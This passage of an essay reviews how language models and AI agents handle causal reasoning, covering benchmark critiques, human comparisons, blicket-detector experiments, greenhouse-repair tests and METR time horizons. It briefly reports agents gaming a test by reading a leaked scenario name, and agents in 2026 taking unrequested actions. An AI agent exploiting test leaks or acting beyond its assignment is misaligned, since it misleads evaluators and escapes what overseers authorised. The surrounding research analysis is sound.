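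Deleting one probability also leaves useful information. Suppose the question is which of two probabilities is larger, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If we can see only one, and it is 0.9, the missing one is probably smaller. Guessing this way is right three times out of four on average, or 25 points above chance. CLadder's numbers don't follow this pattern exactly, but similar guessing could explain why the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

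This argument doesn't cover the case in which all the probabilities are missing, but some answers don't depend on them. For example, one independent cause does not affect another, whatever the probabilities are. For other questions, a model can use everyday knowledge, such as that vaccines usually save lives. Some of what remains is valid causal reasoning, some is background knowledge and some is probably the kind of pattern the forest found, but we can't work out the proportions from the deletions.

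Deleting single words produced more damaging results. Clarke and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 a question 100 times, and it was right every time. When they deleted the word "hard" from "hard-working", it was wrong almost every time. On a nearly identical question with other names, it was right only 8 per cent of the time, and deleting various unimportant words raised this to nearly 100 per cent. No causal consideration could justify such changes. The model was probably answering without extended reasoning, since with reasoning it got 99 per cent of questions of this type right. If so, the result suggests that GPT-5.2's immediate answers are fragile, but doesn't show how fragile its longer reasoning is.

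Researchers could make the test fairer in two ways. They could let models reply that a question has no definite answer, and check whether they give that reply when the needed information is missing. They could also write questions in which the surface pattern points to the wrong answer. A model that reasons about causes should cope with both changes, unlike the forest.

### The puzzle of CounterBench

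Clarke and colleagues also tested seven commercial models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, on *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with invented names. If models had learned to reason about causes, and not just to recognise CLadder's patterns, they should do well on similar questions written by other people. All seven scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, which is what guessing would produce, because half of the correct answers are "yes".

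One of the questions goes roughly like this. Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. The absence of Druk causes Plog, Plog causes Skrim, and Skrim or Druk causes Zimb. Zimb causes Yurd, and Yurd causes Wrox. Would Wrox occur without Nuv and Splee? The answer is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. This answer depends on assuming that each event occurs exactly when its stated causes do. In questions where two events "together" cause a third, both are necessary.

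The prompt greatly affects the score. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 52.8 per cent when simply asked the questions, and 89.4 per cent when the prompt contained worked examples and told it to list the rules, apply the change, follow the consequences and check them. The lower score is close to the 52.2 per cent that Clarke and colleagues found using what they call a one-word prompt. Two doctoral students who knew about causal inference got 97.75 per cent on 200 of the questions, but they had practice examples and guidelines beforehand and needed four hours, or over a minute per question.

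A model that scores 50 per cent may also be giving the same answer every time rather than guessing. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini did this in four of the five categories, which yields exactly 50 per cent when half of the correct answers are "yes". Such a score doesn't show what the model could do under a different prompt.

The prompt explains much less well why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored 50.3 and 52.1 per cent, because they could have worked through the rules before giving their one-word answers. With the same amount of reasoning, the same models got 94.0 and 93.4 per cent of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals right. Clarke and colleagues would say that the models had learned only CLadder's patterns. But an older model could solve most of the CounterBench questions once it was told how to proceed. It seems at least as likely that something went wrong in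 the run, for instance in how the software read the replies or matched them to the correct answers. Another team should repeat the run before anyone relies on these two scores.

CounterBench looks mostly sound, as the students could hardly have agreed with its answers so often if many were wrong. But the first worked example in Chen and colleagues' prompt contradicts itself. Pexu always causes kraz, and hwax occurs only when pexu occurs without kraz. Hwax can therefore never occur, but in the example someone has observed it. This leaves the question without a sensible answer, and some of the 1,200 questions may have the same fault.

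The random forest scored 79.1 per cent on CounterBench, far above every commercial model. Clarke and colleagues say that it "transfers" better than the language models, which suggests that they trained it on CLadder, but they do not specify the training data for this figure. The forest had failed completely on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, the questions most like those in CounterBench, so a general skill learned from CLadder can't explain its score.

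A surface pattern in CounterBench is a more plausible explanation. In a simple chain of causes, removing the first event always prevents the last one. The last event usually still occurs only if there is an "or", a rule about something's absence, or another route to the outcome. The word "or" is therefore a good clue that the answer is yes, and its presence was one of the forest's features. If the forest was trained on some CounterBench answers, it could easily have learned this. If it was trained only on CLadder, its success remains hard to explain. In either case, outscoring the language models by using a clue does not show that the forest reasons better than they do.

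### Replacing the meaningful names

A different way to check for memorised answers is to keep a question's logic and remove its familiar words. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, replaced the names of variables with symbols, so that "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2. The graph and the numbers stayed the same. They tested five models of between 3.8 and 14 billion weights on 1,500 CLadder questions:

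| Level of question | Correct with names | Correct with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% |

The models scored close to chance on questions about associations, with or without symbols. They did best on questions about interventions, but symbols lowered their score there by 7.6 points, which was most of their margin above chance. The drop was 21 points for stories about vaccines and 12 for stories about smoking, subjects on which people have written a great deal about what causes what. Replacing names that were already invented with symbols made no difference.

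The scores of nine larger models, each with at least 70 billion weights, fell from 64.2 to 57.5 per cent on questions about interventions, so size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem.

One of the questions offers a possible explanation. Assigning a drug to patients raises the share with low cholesterol from 71 to 76 per cent and lowers the share who have a sister from 48 to 8 per cent. The question is whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. The correct answer is no. The story, though absurd, requires that the drug affect cholesterol only through whether patients have a sister, so low cholesterol became more common because fewer patients had one. The effect of having a sister is therefore 0.05 / (−0.40) = −0.125. Comparing only the first two numbers wrongly suggests that the answer is yes.

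The model Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer with 99 per cent confidence when the question mentioned sisters. When the question used symbols instead, it switched to "yes" with 55 per cent confidence. It had probably been relying on the fact that sisters do not affect cholesterol, and without that fact it gave the answer that the quick comparison suggests.

This is good evidence that such models rely on familiar content, but two problems make the figures less reliable. First, the replacement sometimes made a question unclear. In one case the data still referred to people who "drink coffee" while the question used "X2 coffee", so the reader had to guess that these meant the same thing. Second, on CLadder, Yu and Zhou scored each model on the first word of its reply, so it could not write out any calculations before answering.

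The drops were much larger on two tests of everyday causal knowledge, 29.6 points on CRASS and about 18 on e-CARE, where the researchers replaced every noun with a symbol. A person would do badly too, because the answers depended on what the nouns meant. For example, a question might ask what would have happened if a woman had dropped a pillow instead of a glass. If the pillow and the glass are renamed X2 and X3, no one can tell which would have broken.

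Reasoning seems to make models less dependent on names. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder. In Clarke and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.2 per cent on CLadder's easy questions, 94.1 per cent on those with invented words and 95.2 per cent on those that contradict common sense. Exposure to CLadder might have helped it with all three kinds of question, but GPT-5.5 didn't need prior knowledge of what causes what in the real world to answer them.

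### Questions without a single right answer

Counterfactual questions outside the laboratory seldom come with a list of rules. People ask what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, and a good answer might discuss slower growth of the mobile internet or different ways of arranging to meet friends. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions in *The Illusion of What If*, of which 113 are on science and technology, 79 are on history and society, and 28 combine the two.

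Another language model, GPT-5.4, scores the answers. It breaks each answer into claims and causal links and checks whether the answer supports each link. It then rates the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the imagined premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of these two measures.

| Model | Supported links, science | Supported links, society | Final score, all questions |
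|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 57.4 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1 | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4 | 52.3 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.4 | 49.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.9 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.7 | 49.6 | 52.0 |

Every model supported its causal links better on scientific questions than on social ones, by 8 to 16 points. The gap in meeting the requirements was only 2 to 5 points. On social questions, then, the models covered roughly what they should but more often failed to explain how one development would lead to the next. Missing steps of this kind were the most common fault in every model's weaker answers. GPT-5.5 drifted from the premise in about 15 per cent of its weaker answers, compared with 30 to 39 per cent for the other models.

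Physics limits what can follow from a change much more tightly than history does, so a gap of this sort would not be surprising in people either. Wang and colleagues' automatic scores agreed fairly well with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.94 between human raters. But their main results include no answers written by people, so we can't tell whether 64.6 is above or below what a well-informed person would score.

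The measure of supported links also assesses what an answer says without checking whether it is true, so a confident but wrong answer could score well. The ranking deserves more caution than the gap between science and society, because GPT-5.4 and the winning model come from the same company, while the gap appears for all six models.

### How people do on similar questions

Most of these tests compare models' answers with the correct answers. CLadder is poorly suited to comparing models with ordinary people, because many of its questions require university statistics and a pen and paper. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), Dettki, Lake and colleagues used simpler questions that psychologists had already put to 48 students.

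Each question described two independent causes of one effect. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The students and the models estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely one of these three variables was, given what they knew about the others.

Correct reasoning about such cases includes a pattern called explaining away. Suppose a doll falls silent if its battery is flat or its speaker is broken, and for no other reason, and each fault independently affects 10 per cent of dolls. The share of silent dolls is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the chance that a silent doll has a flat battery is 0.1 / 0.19, or 53 per cent. If we then find that its speaker is broken, that explains the silence, and the chance of a flat battery falls back to 10 per cent. If we instead find that the speaker works, the battery must be flat.

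People follow this pattern only weakly. The students lowered their estimate of one cause a little when they learned of the other, but not by enough. They also tended to make the more basic mistake of thinking that if one cause was present, the other was more likely to be present too. Before we know whether a doll is silent, learning that its speaker is broken should not change our estimate of whether its battery works.

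Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not make this second mistake, while the older GPT-3.5 made it more strongly than the students. None of the four fully followed the pattern of explaining away. When the other cause was present, Gemini lowered its estimate most clearly, GPT-4o lowered its estimate slightly, and Claude and GPT-3.5 wrongly raised theirs. Claude and GPT-4o did correctly raise their estimates sharply when the other cause was absent.

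To measure overall accuracy, Dettki and colleagues fitted a causal model to each participant's answers and calculated how closely the answers followed it. The correlation was 0.88 for GPT-4o and Gemini, 0.83 for Claude, 0.77 for people and 0.50 for GPT-3.5, so by this measure three of the four language models were closer to the normative answers than people were. The measure is lenient because the researchers chose the strength of the causes to suit each participant. Answers could score well by being consistent with each other, even if they didn't match the facts about any real society.

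Later models show explaining away more consistently. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) found it in 27 of 30 models, and in 24 of them it was stronger than in people. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports the same difference between models and people, and describes the models' reasoning as comparatively rule-like. Replacing the content with abstract terms or adding irrelevant text disrupted the reasoning of many of the smaller and older models but hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

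The people may not simply have been wrong. They weren't told whether to ignore causes that the questions didn't mention, and may sensibly have assumed that there were some. Suppose a doll also has a 20 per cent chance of being silent for some other reason, such as a loose wire. A silent doll then has a 28 per cent chance of having a flat battery. Finding a broken speaker lowers this to 10 per cent, and finding a working one raises it only to 36 per cent. These changes are much smaller than without the extra cause, so a person who had loose wires in mind would appear to reason badly.

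The students' answers followed a causal model less closely than those of three language models, yet nobody doubts that people reason about causes. Imperfect answers alone therefore don't show that a model lacks human-like causal reasoning. The kind of mistake is more informative. People neglect explaining away, but they do not reverse their answer because someone deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

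A high score is also limited evidence, even when the questions are new. In nearly all of these tests, the question states what causes what, and the model only has to work out the consequences. Someone trying to work out why a backup failed isn't told what causes what, and usually has to change something to find out.

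## How language models do when they must choose the experiments

A person whose talking doll stops working can replace the battery, then the speaker, to find out which one failed. Researchers set language models a similar problem in interactive tests, using a small invented world with hidden causal rules. The model must decide what to change, read the result and commit to an answer. The rules are usually random, so the answer does not appear in the model's training text. Finding it requires both causal reasoning and the ability to act.

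### The machine that lights up

Psychologists have given young children problems of this kind since 2000, when Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket detector. The machine lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Any one blicket is enough under an "or" rule, while an "and" rule requires all of them at once. Children watch an experimenter try some objects. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes some versions in which children also put objects on the machine themselves.

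With three blocks there are eleven possible rules, according to *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022). Seven are "or" rules, including those with only one blicket, and four are "and" rules. Suppose that blocks A and B together light the machine. Seven of the eleven rules still fit. If A alone then fails to light it, three rules fit, and if B alone also fails, the only remaining rule is the one that requires both A and B. Someone who stopped after the first test and assumed that either block was enough would be wrong.

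Young children are good at inferring causal rules from evidence. In one experiment, participants saw that a machine followed an "and" rule, then saw ambiguous results from new objects on the same machine. Four-year-olds applied the "and" rule to the new objects, while adults tended to fall back on an "or" rule.

*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) presented an early version of the problem for language models. The prompt described which blocks had lit the machine, so the models had no tests to choose. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues turned the problem into a text game. A model could put one object on the machine or take one off at each step, for up to 32 steps, and then had to say which objects were blickets. Each game had four or eight objects, two of which were blickets.

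The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with "and" rules than with "or" rules. A simple program that always made the most informative next move got every answer right under both kinds of rule. At times, some models narrowed down the possibilities more slowly than random moves did.

Some of the errors came from poorly chosen tests, since all the models did better on "and" rules when the researchers gave them the program's results. Even then, only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, so most of the models also drew wrong conclusions from sufficient evidence. When the results were ambiguous, most models favoured "or" rules, as adults do. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models pick up this bias from text written mostly by adults. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

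One remedy was to have the models list many different possible rules, treat them as equally likely, and choose moves that would eliminate as many of them as possible. With enough rules on the list, the models did as well on "and" rules as on "or" rules. They could evidently work with an "and" rule once it was on the list, but seldom came up with one without help.

### Adults and models on the same machine

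In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and six language models the same machine with four objects, two of which could activate it. To solve a trial, a participant had to identify those two objects and the rule.

| | Solved, "and" rule | Solved, "or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
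| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 solved 92 per cent of the "and" trials and the adults 67 per cent. In the trials they solved, both used about the same number of tests, averaging 10.4 for GPT-5 and 11.2 for the adults. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally remained below the top human performers, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. The top performers did need fewer tests, 8.5 on average. GPT-5's lead over ordinary adults is less certain than it looks, because its 24 trials were six arrangements of the objects, each repeated four times.

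Two other groups of people help explain what choosing a test contributes. Like the kitten in the gondola, people in one group only watched the tests and results of someone who explored freely. Under the "and" rule, 45 per cent of them identified the right objects, compared with 69 per cent of those who chose their own tests. People in the other group proposed tests but received the results of someone else's. Only 12 per cent of them identified the right objects, perhaps because they tried to fit those results to the tests they had proposed.

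Four objects are also easy to keep track of. In *CausalLink* (Feng and Rudzicz, 2025), models moved or held geometric shapes to find out whether one shape's movement caused another's. Models with at least 14 billion weights were mostly reliable with two or three shapes, and GPT-4o got 90 per cent of these questions right. With more shapes, up to seven, GPT-4o's accuracy fell below chance. It dates from 2024 and newer models may do much better, but most real systems have far more than seven parts.

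### A greenhouse with a hidden fault

The most demanding of these tests is *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026). In its repair task, the output of an imaginary production system has dropped, and an AI agent has to find out why and recommend a fix. The system, which might be a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. Some controls, called levers, act on the cause of the problem. Others relieve symptoms, do harm or do nothing.

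The names and units are realistic, but a random procedure sets what each control does, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't reliably help identify what is wrong with this one.

In one of these worlds, irrigation runs at about 12.1 pulses a day when the best setting is 25.6. This deprives the plants of a micronutrient, which damages their leaves and lowers the yield. The agent can't see the micronutrient problem, but it can measure dead patches on the leaves. Three treatments reduce the damage without removing its cause, and three other controls lower the yield if set too high. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield, but only because all three depend on when the crop was planted, which the agent can't see either.

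In a good investigation, the agent might first measure 400 units as they are running and find that canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield. It then changes one control at a time, each on a fresh batch of 400 units. Without these experiments, it might recommend changing the temperature, which would not improve yield. Raising irrigation to 20 pulses increases yield, so the agent tries higher values until the yield stops improving. At 25.6 pulses, a typical unit yields about 1,040 grams per square metre per week, compared with about 690 before.

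The agent has 32 turns, in which it can run up to 15 experiments and write programs to analyse its data. On each turn it sees only its latest result and its notes from the turn before. It can use earlier information only if it wrote it down or runs a program on the stored data.

### Scoring a repair

Chen and colleagues compare the recommended fix with the best one that a search of the hidden model can find:

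benefit = (result of the agent's fix − result of doing nothing) / (result of the best fix − result of doing nothing)

A negative benefit counts as zero, and a fix succeeds if its benefit is at least 0.9. Measured by yield, a fix that brought the greenhouse to 950 would score (950 − 690) / (1,040 − 690) = 0.74 and fail. To succeed, it would have to bring the yield to at least 1,005. The agent therefore needs roughly the right dose as well as the right control.

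The agent must also explain the fault by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause, listing the signals that are only correlated with the outcome, and stating whether each lever helps or harms. In the greenhouse, the explanation is scored on these three items, each worth up to 1 point, and the average must be at least 0.8. An agent that named only one of the two misleading signals would get half a point for that item and could still pass with an average of 0.83 (2.5 / 3). An agent that named soil moisture as the signal marking the hidden cause could not pass. A repair is accepted only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

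Averaged over three runs on 54 test worlds, GPT-6 Astra's repairs were accepted 43 per cent of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol's 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5's 17 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model tested scored below 4 per cent. Scores vary a lot between runs. Sol scored 43, 22 and 31 per cent on the same worlds, so a single run could put it level with Astra's average or far below it.

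Nobody has reported how people do on the same task, so these figures don't show that AI agents fall short of people. People contributed to the results only by checking a sample of labels in another part of the study. An engineer would know how to run a controlled trial, but with 25 controls, random roles and 15 experiments, she might well fail often too.

### What a short script can do

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with a scripted procedure that uses no language model. The script takes one batch of measurements and ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome. It then tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose of the one or two that look most promising. It found a working fix in 51 per cent of the worlds, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On the full set of 540 worlds, the script found a fix in 52.8 per cent and Claude Opus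 5.5 in 36.5 per cent.

The script tries the most likely controls, which is a sensible way to find a fault and doesn't exploit a flaw in the test, as the random forest that did well on CLadder did. But people worked out this method in advance, and the script would follow it even in a world where it didn't suit the problem. The script also had all its data in memory throughout, while the agents could use earlier results only through their notes or by running a program on the stored data. A working fix is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands the system. A correct explanation is better evidence, because the script did poorly at stating the mechanism. Every model that fixed more than a tenth of the worlds scored 10 to 22 percentage points lower when its explanation also had to be right.

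### Where the investigations stop

Because the simulator can grade every setting an agent tries, Chen and colleagues could trace how far each investigation got. These are percentages of the 54 worlds in each model's first run:

| Model | Tested a true lever on its own | Also in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
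| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 43 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Llama 4 Maverick seldom tested the right control. Gemini 3.1 Pro tested one about as often as Claude Opus 5.5 but hardly ever went on to find a working fix. The two GPT-6 models nearly always found a relevant control. When they failed, they had usually missed the right dose or a second control. Sol also recommended some working fixes that it had never tested, so it must have worked them out from other results or guessed correctly.

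Across all the models, agents that had run a working fix then recommended it 95 per cent of the time. They could recognise a fix that worked, and mostly failed because they hadn't run one.

Some failures also came from the conditions of the test, because the scores depend on the model's runtime and the number of experiments allowed as well as on the model. When the researchers let GPT-6 Astra see its whole history instead of only its latest result and its notes, its accepted repairs rose from 41 to 56 per cent. Sol did not improve when it could see its history. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 17 to 30 per cent when it had 30 experiments instead of 15.

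### Two causes at once

Each world has one of nine kinds of hidden structure. The next table shows the percentage of working fixes for six of these kinds. Opus's figures come from one run on 60 worlds of each kind, and the GPT-6 models' figures come from three runs on six worlds.

| What makes the world hard | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
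| A control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| The correlation points the wrong way | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In the last two rows, 6 per cent is a single success in 18 attempts. The script never solved either kind.

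When a problem has two independent causes, the agent probably misses the second because fixing the first brings a real improvement, which it takes as a sign that it has finished. If each cause accounted for half of the loss, fixing one would give a benefit of only 0.5. In three of the subgroup worlds, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out exactly who should get the treatment but left out the fix for the other cause. When two controls work mainly in combination, neither does much by itself, so the agent has a reason to keep looking. The GPT-6 models often set both controls correctly in such cases, so having to set two controls can't be the whole difficulty.

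The backup agent could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the disk is full and a password has also expired. Deleting old files clears one error message, and an agent that then reports success will leave the office without a backup.

### When someone else poses the question

ACED's other task gives the agent a specific question, such as whether one variable affects another, or which treatment would help without harming a protected group. The agent can still request data and run interventions, but has only four turns. On the simpler yes-or-no questions, nine of 17 models got at least 96 per cent right in at least one version of the task. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90 per cent.

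Gemini could therefore collect and interpret evidence when it knew what to look for, yet it almost never repaired a failing system. It seems to have had more trouble deciding what to investigate than reading the results. The comparison isn't exact, because the worlds in this task have fewer complications and the scoring is different. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored at most 77 per cent on the harder questions. One question had no answer that could be marked correct, and for seven of the ten that ask for a list, the right answer is an empty list, which rewards caution.

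### Right answers without the mechanism

An agent can also succeed at its task without learning what causes what. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents records of imaginary crystals, let them change some properties of one crystal, and asked them to predict the frequency of another. The agents also had to state which properties affected which.

GPT-5.2, working only from records of six variables, predicted the frequency correctly in 92 per cent of cases. But its causal graphs scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 means that every arrow is right and none is missing. For example, a graph with nine arrows would score 0.47 if it included four of the eight true ones. When the model could also run experiments, its graph score rose to 0.80, but its prediction accuracy fell to 80 per cent. This fits the hierarchy theorem, since records can be good enough for prediction without determining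 the causal structure.

Yang and colleagues also found that agents stopped early, leaving about half of their experiments unused. Agents that failed often settled on an explanation that contradicted their own data. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on four-variable worlds rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it had to check its explanation against the data before answering.

In another test, the drone game in *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the available evidence is misleading. The agent decides how strongly to protect each part of a drone, but can inspect only the drones that come back. Most of these have broken antennas, because a working antenna gives away a drone's position and the enemy couldn't detect the drones without one. Strengthening the antenna, which the damage seems to call for, would therefore make the drones easier to detect.

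The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, brought 68.0 per cent of its drones home. The best possible designs would bring home 78 to 85 per cent, and random designs brought home 52 per cent. Only 5 to 7 per cent of sessions received any credit for causal reasoning. This figure is less certain because other language models awarded the credit from a short report, and an agent may understand more than it writes down.

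Some agents found an easier way to learn the hidden rules. The game's software revealed the name of each scenario, and agents that noticed it could infer the trap. Their survival rates on those trials were 18.5 points higher on average than after the researchers removed the name. Using the name took some ingenuity, but it wasn't the kind of experimenting the researchers meant to test.

### Whether the results make a difference

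If an agent learns from its experiments, giving it the wrong results should make it do worse. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gupta, Hartford and Liu that tested this on language-model agents choosing genes to alter and molecules to design. Scrambling the feedback made little difference to the agents' performance, which was also worse than that of standard statistical methods for choosing experiments. The agents may have been relying on what they already knew about genes and molecules instead of learning from the results. People who received someone else's results on the blicket-type machine did far worse, as expected if they were learning from those results.

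That finding can't be true of every agent. In ACED, an agent can't tell what a control does from its name, so one that ignored its results would rarely find the right control and dose, let alone explain the fault. GPT-6 Astra found the control and dose and explained the fault in 43 per cent of the worlds. It may have learned how to run experiments from text or from earlier training, but it must have learned what was wrong with each system by changing something and observing the result. A written test can't establish this, because it supplies the causal facts. Adapting in this way within a single task should count towards agency, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only recite causal knowledge.

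Researchers could strengthen the case by scrambling the results in ACED as well, and by changing a system halfway through an investigation to see whether the agent notices. An agent that passed both checks would be using evidence to pursue a goal, though the goal would still come from the researchers.

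## What AI agents do when they act, and what decides their actions

An AI agent that repairs a fictional greenhouse acts in the ordinary sense of the word, because it changes a control and the result affects what it does next. AI agents now do the same with real files and programs, on jobs that take skilled people hours. It is harder to say how much of this activity to credit to the language model, the runtime around it, and the people who set the goal.

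### How long a job an agent can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

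METR pays specialists to attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent should succeed at 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and 25 per cent of 36-hour tasks. Its success rate should reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

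The horizon has grown very fast, from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to four minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. When METR added a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

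On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), an update based on a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is the latest, but it is second-hand. The 12-hour estimate is older and very imprecise, but it falls within the range METR thought its earlier tasks could measure.

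The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can reflect different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

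### Why long tasks need corrections

A typical long task in METR's sense is like debugging a complicated program, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel.

Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If any mistake ruins the result, it succeeds in 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, of its attempts. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, it succeeds in 0.999^100, or 90 per cent. The steps in real tasks are not independent, but the example shows why recovering from mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon, attributes the horizon's growth mainly to agents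 becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

An AI agent can often deal with some faults that nobody foresaw, and this kind of adaptation within a task counts towards agency. Replaying the commands that repaired last night's backup would go wrong if the disk had a different fault tonight. An ordinary script can include instructions for different faults, but only those its programmer foresaw.

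The horizon is a weaker guide to ordinary work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar for software that people have to rely on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate on internal research tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. By the simplified curve above, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete 93 per cent of three-hour tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such company data that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work.

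The two sets of figures may conflict less than they seem to. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when their work is judged as a whole. METR also measures a task's length by how long it takes someone new to the project, so a job that takes an experienced OpenAI researcher three hours might take METR's specialists much longer. Either way, the dispute is about how well agents do their work, and an agent that fails at a task has still tried to do it.

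In 2026, agents under test also took actions nobody had asked for. OpenAI reports that its safety work grew faster after one such incident in July, which involved the AI company Hugging Face. These actions show that people had not dictated every step, but not that the agents had goals of their own, because an unrequested step can serve an assigned goal, as emptying the recycling bin did for the backup agent. Better evidence would be an agent that pursued the same unassigned goal across unrelated jobs, even when this made it worse at them, and stopped only when its actions no longer served that goal.

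### A predictor with a controller around it

Marcus suspects that much of the recent progress came from "harnesses" (another word for runtimes) and other conventional software rather than from the models. If so, agents seem more capable partly because the software around the models has improved.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the division between model and runtime as the most important fact about how AI agents work. The language model is the "predictive core", and the runtime contains the memory, permissions and stopping rules. The two communicate only through text in an agreed format. The term "Cartesian cut" comes from Descartes' division between mind and body, but the paper uses it for a boundary between two pieces of software and makes no claim about minds.

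Brains have no such boundary. They evolved to control bodies, and they predict because anticipating the result of a movement makes the movement easier to control. This control is layered. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep a person upright and breathing, loops deeper in the brain select between competing actions, and the cerebellum corrects movements for delay and error. The cortex, which makes the most flexible predictions, influences these older systems without replacing them. Signals such as hunger and alertness constantly reach the parts that make decisions, without anyone putting them into words.

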